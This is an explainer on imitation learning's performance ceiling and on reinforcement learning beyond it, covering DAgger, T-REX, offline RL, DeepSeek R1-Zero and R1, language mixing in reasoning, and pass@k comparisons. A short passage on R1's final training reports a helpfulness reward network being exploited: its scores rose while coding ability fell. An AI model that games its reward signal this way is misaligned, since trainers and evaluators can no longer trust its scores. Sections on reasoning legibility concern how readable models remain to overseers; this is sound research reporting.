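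With DAgger, the extra cost grows in proportion to uTε, plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate in the situations the program itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the main term in the example above is 0.1. But if a single mistake can ruin the rest of the task, as when a car goes over a cliff, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2014) uses driving near a cliff to illustrate a related weakness. DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally, however serious the consequences.

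Ross and his co-authors tested DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space. A human expert supplied about 1,000 examples per lap. With ordinary imitation, training on more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the expert's laps were very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the program stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of training.

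The results were similar in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that could simulate the game exactly. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a program that copied it had no examples of what to do right next to one and often got stuck there. In both games, ordinary imitation stopped improving even as the expert supplied more data. DAgger did much better with the same experts, so this plateau was not an example ceiling, although it would look like one on a graph.

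### What the bounds leave open

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that copying can avoid the quadratic growth. It studied training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model by −log p when it gave probability p to the expert's action. Language models use the same loss in pretraining. The paper bounded the difference between entire runs by the copy and the expert, instead of counting mistakes step by step. Suppose each step is worth at most one point, and a copy has a 2% chance of departing from the expert at some stage of a 100-step run. On average, the copy then scores at most 2 points less than the expert. With the same chance of departing during a 200-step run, it scores at most 4 points less.

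This result requires an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, and a model that can represent the expert's policy and uses the same network at every step. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the model's shortfall, as a share of the possible reward, did not grow as the tasks got longer. For experts whose choices vary, a shortfall that grows quadratically with task length can still be unavoidable in the worst case. People's choices vary, so the more favourable result may not always apply to human data.

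All these bounds limit how much worse the copy can be than the expert, but not how much better. Foster and colleagues do not assume that the expert is good. An exact copy of one expert performs as well as that expert, so a copy can do better only by departing from the expert in ways that improve its performance.

### Averaging out mistakes

A model that imitates a group of experts can surpass them by ignoring their rarer choices. Suppose a thousand chess players each find the best move 40% of the time in every position and otherwise choose evenly among six worse moves. The best move is then the most common one, since each of the others is played only 10% of the time. A model that learns these percentages and always plays the most common move will find the best move every time, although every player in its training data misses it 60% of the time.

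If the model instead plays each move as often as the players do, it gains nothing. Zhang and colleagues proved this for a model that has learned its experts' choices perfectly. If each of k experts is equally likely to have supplied the example in any situation, the model's expected reward is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the highest:

R(model) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(expertᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(expertᵢ)

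Engineers use a setting called temperature, τ, to control how closely a program follows the model's probabilities. Usually the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same. In the example above, the chance of playing the best move rises from 40% to 73% at τ = 0.5 and to 99% at τ = 0.2. As τ approaches zero, the program always plays the move with the highest probability, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts.

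The same procedure works for a single expert whose mistakes are random. A player who knows the best move but sometimes slips still chooses it most often, so sampling at a low temperature removes the slips.

Low-temperature imitation fails when the experts share a mistake. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, but 45% choose the same bad one. The model will choose the bad move every time, although most of the players avoid it. More games from the same players would only reinforce the error. Before TD-Gammon, backgammon experts usually slotted with an opening 2-1. A low-temperature copy of those experts would have slotted almost every time, and nothing in its data would have corrected the habit.

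### Chess models that beat their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested this idea with games from Lichess. They trained networks similar to language models, called ChessFormers, on games between players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. Each network learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. It received no ratings, rules or picture of the board. The researchers rated each network by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish. A network lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

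At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. Neither surpassed its teachers at a temperature of 1. A 450-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 93%, so the network trained on players rated up to 1,000 would beat even the best of them most of the time.

The improvement came from small differences in the quality of its moves. The table shows how this network did at three temperatures in positions from 100 games against the weakest level of Stockfish.

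| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Moves matching Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

The lowest temperature raised the chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. We would expect this pattern if weak players often play reasonably and then make a serious mistake at a critical moment. Different players make different mistakes, so a majority vote removes many of them.

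The network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because its data was less varied. They argue that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1,500-rated player does not resemble a 2,000-rated player in the same way. They measured how widely players' choices spread over the legal moves, and the spread narrowed as the rating limit rose. But they could measure this only in positions that occurred more than a hundred times, which excludes most of the middle of the game.

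The results therefore suggest that averaging raises the ceiling but does not remove it. Averaging raised the first network's rating by about 450 to 500 points, the second's by about 200 and the third's by too little to detect. But the networks were fairly small and all had the same design, so their size may also have stopped them near 1,500. Training the same network on games by much stronger players would help to separate these explanations. If it still stopped near 1,500, the network would probably be the limit.

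A majority vote also cannot choose a move that nobody in the data would play. For example, a program that always played the most likely human move would never have chosen AlphaGo's move 37. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

### Combining what different people know

Averaging treats everyone's opinion as equally relevant, but people tend to write more about subjects they know. Abreu and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to surpass its sources: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalisation. Denoising is the averaging just described. Selection means relying on different people for different subjects, and generalisation means combining their knowledge to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

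Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly but only 10% of medical ones, while a doctor does the reverse. On an equal mixture of questions, each gets 50% right. Suppose also that the lawyer writes 90% of the legal text and the doctor writes 90% of the medical text. A model that imitates this text will be right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time in both subjects, so it beats both experts overall, even at a temperature of 1. The proof that sampling cannot beat the best expert does not apply here, because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to have written about every subject.

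For two experts, a and b, this can only work if

E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0

where r is how well each expert does on a question, g is the share of the text on that question that each wrote, and E is the average over all questions. In the example, this comes to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The condition fails if people who are wrong about a subject write about it most.

Abreu and colleagues tested all three routes with simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places, so that a language model could not already know the answers. In the denoising test, each expert knew each fact with a given probability and otherwise believed a random falsehood. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

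To test selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas of expertise. The model reached almost perfect accuracy even when each expert knew just 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

Generalisation was harder and required the model to combine two facts that no single expert knew together, such as where a person was born and which language people speak there. The model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing method. Varying the wording of the facts raised this to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to more than 60%. Once the model has written down the birthplace, each remaining step is a question that some expert could answer.

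These experiments test knowledge that somebody already has, at least in pieces. The simulated experts also made random mistakes or had separate specialities, while real people often learn from the same books. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories leave out skill discovery. This is the most important omission for the question of whether imitation can find something new.

### Inferring the goal from poor demonstrations

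Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out a reward from demonstrations. If a program could infer the goal from failed attempts, as a person can when watching a child learn to ride a bicycle, it could practise until it did better than any attempt it had seen. However, the usual versions look for a reward that makes the demonstrator's behaviour nearly optimal, so a program that learns from poor demonstrations performs poorly too.

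Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, avoided this by ranking the demonstrations. In their method, T-REX, a neural network assigns a reward to each situation, and training adjusts the network until better demonstrations receive higher totals. If two runs, i and j, have total rewards of Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the model's probability that j is better is

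P(j better than i) = exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

With totals of 2 and 3, for example, the probability is about 0.73. If j ranks higher, training pushes this probability towards 1. A second program then learns by RL to maximise the reward the network inferred.

Suppose a walking robot makes three runs, ranked from worst to best, that cover one, two and three metres before it falls. A reward of one point per metre fits that ranking, and it also gives ten points for a ten-metre run, which nobody has demonstrated. RL can then use a reward inferred from the ranking to train the robot to walk farther than it did in any of the three runs.

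In one experiment, Brown and colleagues trained simulated robots to move forward as fast as possible. The demonstrations came from a program at different stages of its training, and the researchers kept only the worst ones. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the smallest set contained nine runs. Their method, T-REX, trained a reward network on 5,000 pairs of short segments cut from the ranked runs. Across the robot tasks and a set of Atari games, T-REX often performed more than twice as well as the best demonstration.

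In the robot experiment, the demonstrators were programs and the rankings came from the true score, so the rankings were more reliable than a person's opinion would usually be. Brown and colleagues report that T-REX still works when the rankings contain many errors, but a consistent bias could do more harm than random errors. If judges always prefer a robot that looks steady, for example, the network may learn to reward steadiness instead of speed. The robot's performance would then be limited by the judges' bias rather than by the quality of the demonstrations.

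### Joining the good parts of different attempts

A fixed set of examples can also contain all the pieces of a good solution without containing the whole solution. Suppose one person walks straight from the entrance of a maze to a fountain and then gets lost. Another wanders from the entrance to the same fountain, then walks straight to the exit. Copying either person, or a random mixture of both, gives a poor route, but joining the first person's path to the fountain with the second person's path from there to the exit gives a good one.

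Offline reinforcement learning can find this route if the records include rewards. It learns from a fixed dataset without trying anything new. For each situation s and action a, it estimates the total future reward, Q, by repeatedly applying a rule of this form:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) − b(s, a) + average of max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the recorded reward, s′ is a possible next situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. A high value at the fountain raises the value of every action that leads to it, whoever took that action. The penalty b is larger for actions that appear rarely in the data. Without it, the program might choose an action only because a lack of data had made its estimated value too high.

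Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared this approach with imitation, which they call behavioural cloning. In their analysis, C* measures how well the dataset covers the situations and actions of the best policy. It equals 1 when the data comes from the best policy itself, and it is larger when the coverage is worse. For a task with a maximum total reward of 1 and an effective length of H steps, their bound on how far imitation falls below the best policy includes the term

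(C* − 1)H / 2

which does not depend on the amount of data. With C* = 1.01 and H = 100, it is 0.5, half of the maximum reward. Every term in the corresponding bound for offline RL shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. These are upper limits on the shortfall, so they do not prove that imitation will do this badly. They do show that more data of the same quality can guarantee the best policy for offline RL but not for copying.

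Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions in small grid worlds, mazes, simulated robot tasks and Atari games. In several long tasks, offline RL did better than imitation. With careful tuning, it could do so even when both learned from the same amount of expert data. In theory, RL with sufficiently noisy data can also beat imitation of an expert, especially in long tasks. But if the data comes from a perfect expert and nothing is known about the task's structure, both methods have the same worst-case guarantee. Some earlier experiments had found that imitation worked better.

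Offline RL still depends on people or programs having tried each part of the solution. If nobody in the maze records took the passage from the fountain to the exit, no route pieced together from those records will include it.

### Whether predicting people requires more than human ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that training language models such as GPTs (the family behind ChatGPT) to predict human text does not limit them to human intelligence. He reasoned that predicting what someone will write can be harder than writing it.

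One of his examples is a list in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Someone can write an entry by choosing 89 and 97 and multiplying them to get 8,633. A model is given 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict that 89 comes next. Computers can easily multiply primes with hundreds of digits, but no known method lets an ordinary computer factor the product in a reasonable time. The results section of a scientific paper poses a similar problem. The researchers only have to report what happened in the laboratory, while a perfect predictor would have to work it out in advance.

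The argument shows that the training task has no built-in limit at human level, not that a model will ever get that far. No training procedure could make a language model factor arbitrarily large numbers. A model can also greatly reduce its average error by learning grammar and common facts. Difficult entries are a small part of the data, so they may have little effect on what it learns.

Even if a model acquires superhuman abilities, predicting people well does not lead it to show those abilities. A perfect predictor continuing a beginner's chess game should make a beginner's mistakes, because those are the most likely next moves. Understanding chess better might help it predict which mistakes the beginner will make, but it would not make the predicted moves any better. Zhang and colleagues give a formal version of this argument for equally represented experts. They prove that, at a temperature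 of 1, a perfect predictor of those experts never does better than the best of them.

Yudkowsky's argument and this reply are compatible, because his argument is about what a network may have to learn and the reply is about how it uses what it has learned. In the list of primes, a model that could factor 8,633 to predict the next entry could also factor it for a user who asked. But a model that predicts chess players' moves has no such direct use for a move better than anyone would make, unless something other than prediction selects it. Search or RL can select such a move. For language models, researchers use pass@k to estimate how much RL draws on abilities the model already had.

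### When the example ceiling is real

A model that imitates several teachers performs at their average level if it reproduces their mix of choices perfectly, samples from that mix unchanged, and learns from teachers who were equally likely to have supplied the example in any situation. Under these conditions it cannot surpass the best teacher, and it equals the best only if all the teachers are equally good. Few real systems meet these conditions, because engineers often lower the sampling temperature, which makes the model favor its most likely choices, and because people write more about some subjects than others.

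At a low temperature, a model trained by imitation is limited by the quality of its teachers' most common choice. That choice can be far above any individual's level when mistakes are frequent and independent, as they seem to be among 1,000-rated chess players. It may be little or no better when the teachers have studied the same material and learned the same habits. Imitation is therefore most likely to reach a ceiling at the frontier of a field, where few people know more than the rest and even the best may share a mistake.

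Rankings and rewards can take a system further than copying, but they do so by adding information about which examples are better. T-REX and offline RL show that examples can contain more than copying gets out of them, which is consistent with the claim that copying has a ceiling. The Go network trained on human games made almost no use of the games' results, so it had little information for identifying a mistake that most of the human players made.

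Compounding errors or too small a network can also stop an imitator from improving. To rule these out, researchers would need to let the imitator practise recovering from its own mistakes, as in DAgger, and show that the same network improves with better teachers. If it still stops at the level of its teachers' most common choices, their example probably limits it.

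## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reasoning learned without human worked solutions, 2025

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a language model that learned to reason by RL without fine-tuning on worked solutions. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) justified skipping the fine-tuning with a version of the example ceiling. They argued that human examples also keep a model from exploring better, "non-human-like reasoning pathways", and they expected RL with fewer restrictions to produce new ways of reasoning.

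One of their arguments is that written human solutions often leave out the steps in which someone reflects on the work or checks it. A mathematician may try three approaches before the fourth succeeds, but publish only the fourth. A model that copies her solution has no example of how to notice a mistake and start again. The program that copied an expert at Super Mario Bros. had a similar problem. This limit comes from what people write down, and their actual reasoning may be much better.

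### What R1-Zero started with

R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages and e-books, whereas AlphaGo Zero had begun with random settings. The text included a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of written reasoning. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, from which RL could select the good ones. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it did not add such text deliberately.

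People also supplied the problems. DeepSeek's collection for RL had 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and competitions, along with problems in programming, science and logic. Each came with a reference answer or a set of tests, so a computer could check the model's work. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

The researchers gave R1-Zero brief instructions to write out its reasoning and then its answer, each between a pair of markers. They did not suggest any strategy, such as checking the result, because they wanted to see what the model would develop by itself.

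### How GRPO works

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares a model's answers to the same question with one another. For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. An answer earned an accuracy reward of 1 if its final result was correct and 0 if it was not. A separate format reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning between the markers. The algorithm then gave each answer i an advantage:

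Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose all 16 answers follow the format and 4 are correct. The format reward cancels out because every answer receives it, leaving rewards with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. The advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, for each correct answer and about −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

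Rare successes have a larger effect. If only one of the 16 answers is correct, its advantage is about +3.87. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question in that round. The method therefore depends on a base model that already succeeds sometimes, which is why the starting-model ceiling matters for R1-Zero.

The algorithm adjusts the model to increase the average, over the 16 answers, of

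min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε were 0.2, raising a correct answer's probability by more than 20% would bring no further benefit in that round. This discourages large changes to the model based on a few lucky answers.

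The last term penalises the model for moving away from a reference model. D estimates the KL divergence between the two, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The human-trained anchor in Diplomacy stayed fixed, but DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference with the latest version of the model during training. The penalty therefore slowed R1-Zero's departure from its human-trained starting point but did not anchor it there.

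An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), usually trains a second network of about the same size to predict the reward from a partly written answer. This is difficult when the model may later discard what it has written. GRPO needs no second network because it compares each answer's reward with the group's average. In a test on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when PPO used a common default setting, but came close after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage may therefore be that it is simpler and takes less compute.

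None of R1-Zero's rewards depended on whether a person could follow the reasoning. A correct answer with the markers in the right places earned the same reward whether the text before it was a clear argument or a jumble.

### Higher scores and longer answers

DeepSeek tracked progress with the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. Accuracy, averaged over several attempts at each question, rose from 15.6% at the start of RL to 77.9%. DeepSeek had reported 71.0% in the January 2025 version of the paper. The difference probably comes from further training. In the run described in the current version, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length after about 8,200 steps and continued training to step 10,400. Accuracy and answer length both jumped when the maximum was doubled.

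Taking a majority vote over 64 answers raised the January model's accuracy from 71.0% to 86.7%. The vote removes scattered mistakes, as low-temperature sampling did for the chess models.

The largest gains were on hard problems. On MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, accuracy at the lowest three levels quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. At the highest level it rose from about 55% to 90%.

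Memorised answers are unlikely to explain much of this, because R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad (CNMO), which took place after the July 2024 cut-off for the base model's training data. Some AIME questions could still have been in that data, since the 2024 AIME took place before the cut-off and DeepSeek's filter for test questions could have missed paraphrases.

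R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. Guo and colleagues counted ten words often used when checking reasoning, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many at the end of training as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. In one answer from partway through training, the model squared both sides of an equation twice, then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and began again from the original equation.

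Word counts are only a rough measure of how often a model checks its work, because longer answers can contain more of every word and a model can write "wait" without finding a mistake. Still, no fine-tuning examples had taught R1-Zero to stop and reconsider, and this behavior became more common as its accuracy improved. It could have come across the behavior in pretraining, for example in online discussions where people correct themselves.

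These results show that a model can learn to reason well without fine-tuning on human solutions, but not that human solutions would have held it back. To test that, DeepSeek would have had to fine-tune another copy of the base model on human solutions and then apply the same RL. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, was trained from the same base model with some fine-tuning and RL and scored only 39.2% on the AIME, but its training differed from R1-Zero's in many respects. The AIME is also a poor test of whether R1-Zero went beyond human reasoning, because the best students answer every question correctly.

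### The cost to readability

R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, sometimes within a single answer. Guo and colleagues suggest that the mixing comes from the base model's Chinese and English training text. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, they added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

If 180 of 200 words are in the target language, the language reward is 0.9. This incentive is mild compared with the accuracy reward. A correct answer with half of its reasoning in the wrong language would receive 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, while a wrong answer entirely in the right language would receive 1.

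To find out whether the reward reduced performance, the researchers trained a smaller model with and without it. This model had 7 billion parameters (adjustable settings), compared with R1's 671 billion, and had already learned from R1's reasoning. Without the reward, its language became steadily less consistent as RL continued. With the reward, consistency remained stable, mathematics scores were about the same, and coding scores were slightly lower.

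This is direct evidence of a trade-off between performance and one part of legibility, since the two runs differed only in the reward. But the loss was small and limited to coding, and it may be partly due to chance. The reward also measures only which language the words belong to. Repetitive or confused English would earn the full reward. A clear argument that switches to Chinese halfway through would earn less, even though a bilingual reader might follow it easily. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much performance a model would lose if it had to write reasoning that people could follow. It also didn't test faithfulness, which later studies examined in other models.

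Although some readers found R1-Zero hard to follow, ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reported "little to no evidence of incoherence" in R1-Zero's answers to ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, concluded that models don't need examples of human reasoning to reason legibly in fields where a computer can check the result.

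The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. ARC Prize described an impression and gave no measure of coherence, and R1-Zero solved only 14% of the puzzles. DeepSeek saw the model's output on a much wider range of questions. Both reports may be accurate if R1-Zero wrote clearly on some kinds of tasks but not others.

### Rewriting the reasoning for people

To make R1 easier to use, DeepSeek prepared several thousand examples in a more human style. It started with R1-Zero's answers and kept those that were correct and reasonably readable. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote many more, using the annotators' versions as examples, and people checked the results. People therefore shaped the style of reasoning that a machine had originally produced.

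R1 uses "I" more often as a result, whereas R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided the first person. Guo and colleagues warn that this first-person style may lead users to trust the model too much. They attribute R1's vivid, human-sounding reasoning mainly to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" rather than to human-like intelligence. Readers who find R1 easier to understand may partly be responding to its tone.

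Training then had four stages. DeepSeek fine-tuned the original base model, not R1-Zero, on the rewritten examples to produce Dev1. RL with the language-consistency reward turned Dev1 into Dev2. DeepSeek used Dev2 to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, discarding those with mixed languages or long paragraphs. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model again on the whole set to produce Dev3. A final round of RL, which also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness, produced R1.

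The table shows scores on the AIME, the CNMO, GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). IF-Eval measures how well a model follows formatting instructions.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
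| LiveCodeBench | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| IF-Eval | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |

Dev1 scored 19 points lower than R1-Zero on the AIME and 30 points lower on the CNMO, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of starting examples. But Dev1 was trained from the base model, not from R1-Zero, by fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, with no RL yet. Copying the rewritten reasoning in those examples greatly improved the base model's AIME score, from 15.6% to 59.0%.

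The later stages give better evidence of whether the human-style start did lasting harm to performance. AIME scores caught up with R1-Zero's by Dev3, but CNMO and GPQA scores never did. R1 finished about nine points behind R1-Zero on CNMO and four behind on GPQA. One possible reason is that the human-style start led R1 away from some of R1-Zero's more effective reasoning. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond "the limitations of current human priors".

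Another possibility is that R1 reasons for less time. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, ARC Prize found that R1-Zero used about 11,000 tokens on average and R1 about 6,000. R1 also had to learn many other tasks, and its training used different rewards and data. To help separate these causes, researchers could fine-tune one copy of the base model on R1-Zero's raw answers and another on the rewritten ones, then train both with identical RL.

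R1 did much better than R1-Zero on programming, and the gain began with the human-style examples, which included thousands of competition problems. The size of the gain is uncertain because R1-Zero's score on LiveCodeBench, the programming benchmark, may come from an earlier copy of the model. That score is identical in both versions of the paper, although R1-Zero's AIME and GPQA scores changed.

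In the final round of RL, DeepSeek used a reward based on opinion, scoring helpfulness with a network trained on ranked answers. In one experiment, the network's scores kept rising while the model got worse at programming problems from the website Codeforces. This resembles a rater ceiling, though the judge was a network and was judging helpfulness, not programming. DeepSeek had avoided such networks when training R1-Zero because models can learn to exploit their errors, and it used them for only a few hundred steps when training R1.

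Smaller models learned to reason well by imitating R1. DeepSeek fine-tuned models from other developers on its set of 800,000 examples, a procedure known as distillation. The examples included steps that human solutions tend to omit, namely checking work and starting over. After this training, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME, and Guo and colleagues report that distillation worked better for this model than applying RL to it directly.

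### Why reasoning models mix languages

If mixing languages helps a model think, preventing the mixing should reduce accuracy. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, tested this with R1, several of its distilled versions and other reasoning models. They did not test R1-Zero because doing so would have required too much computation. Their main task was a set of puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie.

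The models mixed languages more as the puzzles got harder. They mixed them least when the question was in English or Chinese, and they usually gave the final answer in the language of the question. This fits the reward in ordinary reasoning training, which checks the answer but not the language of the reasoning.

Wang and colleagues then restricted which scripts three of the distilled models could use while reasoning. On English, French and Chinese questions, the models were about as accurate when limited to the language's own script as when unrestricted, but less accurate when forced to use the other script (Chinese characters for English and French, Latin for Chinese). On Arabic, Hindi and Japanese questions, reasoning in Latin or Chinese characters worked much better than reasoning in the native script. For Hindi, switching to Latin script raised accuracy by 44% to 115%.

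Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters was no better than allowing one of them, so the models seem to have benefited from using a language they knew well rather than from mixing languages. However, the method cannot distinguish English from French or Spanish, because all three use the Latin script.

Wang and colleagues cite a study by Tian Xie and colleagues in which answers without language mixing were more accurate on logic problems. This doesn't establish that mixing is harmful, because models mix more on hard problems, which they are also more likely to get wrong.

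Wang and colleagues also converted the activations at each layer into the word the network would produce if it stopped there. When the largest distilled model worked on Hindi puzzles, these words were mostly in Latin script until the final layers. The share of Latin script rose with puzzle difficulty, both inside the network and in the written reasoning. Forcing such a model to write only in Hindi might therefore make its reasoning easier for a Hindi speaker to read but less representative of what the network is doing.

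RL can strengthen this preference for a familiar language. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) trained small models with GRPO on school mathematics problems translated into five languages. When Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the Ukrainian problems, its accuracy rose from 54% to 71%, while the share of Ukrainian words in its reasoning fell from 83% to almost zero. Nearly all the other words were English. When the same model trained on the Chinese problems instead, 94% of its words were still Chinese at the end.

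The switch to English probably begins when the model happens to reason in English during training. If those attempts succeed more often, GRPO gives them positive advantages and makes English more likely. Adding a language-consistency reward kept the Llama model's reasoning in Ukrainian but reduced its gain in accuracy. Making its sampled answers less varied had a similar effect, leaving 82% of the words in Ukrainian and accuracy at 64%. Keeping the reasoning readable reduced accuracy more here than in DeepSeek's experiment, probably because these small models were much worse at reasoning in Ukrainian than in English.

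The model drifts towards the human language it knows best, which gives little support to the idea that RL leads models to invent a private language. A model can also switch languages without going through RL itself. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter distilled model, which had learned by copying R1's output. DeepSeek had started its language experiment from the same model. They told it to reason in the language of each question. In Bengali, it did so 98% of the time on easy mathematics problems and less than 2% of the time at the next level of difficulty, yet its accuracy rose from 47.5% to 50.9%. In Swahili, accuracy rose from 4.5% to 35.7% as the model stopped reasoning in Swahili, even though the problems were harder.

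## Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the pretrained model, 2025–2026

R1-Zero's gains in mathematics don't show whether RL taught it to solve problems its base model couldn't, or only made it more reliable on problems the base model already solved occasionally. If RL only made it more reliable, the base model would still be a ceiling on what it could solve, even though it needed no human worked solutions. Researchers have tried to settle the question for other models with pass@k.

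### What pass@k measures

Pass@k is the share of a test's problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. It is the average of 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ over the problems, where s is the model's chance of solving a given problem on each try. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each of them 2% of the time. After RL, the model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one try, the RL model scores 45% and the base model 2%. With 256 tries, the base model scores about 99% (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶), while the RL model can't score above 50%. The base model overtakes the RL model at about 35 tries.

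In practice, researchers draw n answers to each problem, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of k answers would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If one of four answers is correct and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs include the correct answer, so the estimate is 50%.

When the curves cross as they do in this example, the RL model has lost something that the base model could do. It may also have gained something, but the average does not show this. A model that became able to solve one new problem but unable to solve two others would produce a similar crossing, so researchers also need to compare the models problem by problem. A high score at k = 256 also does not make the base model more useful unless someone can pick out the one correct answer from the 255 others.

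Lucky guesses are a more serious difficulty. Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 23% chance of getting a given question right at least once in 256 tries, and a 64% chance in 1,024. Guessing probably helps base models more than RL models, because base models give a wider range of answers.

### Base models given hundreds of tries

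Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and most came from Alibaba's Qwen family. RL started directly from base models for mathematics, as it did for R1-Zero, but from models that already had some fine-tuning for programming and images. The largest k (attempts per problem) was usually 128, 256 or 1,024.

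The RL models did better on the first try, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at k = 128. Two RL models with especially good AIME scores began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but eventually fell behind.

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves and tested it at several stages of training. The table shows its scores on 821 competition problems that were not in its training set.

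| Training | One try | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| RL, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| RL, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| RL, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain on the first try came early, and most of the loss at 256 tries came later. Changing the algorithm made little difference. Six RL algorithms scored between 67.0% and 69.7% with 256 tries, all close to the base model's score.

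Comparing results problem by problem supports the same conclusion. On the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of which were among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the RL model solved one that its starting model missed, and missed four that its starting model solved. The programming result is stronger evidence, because a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

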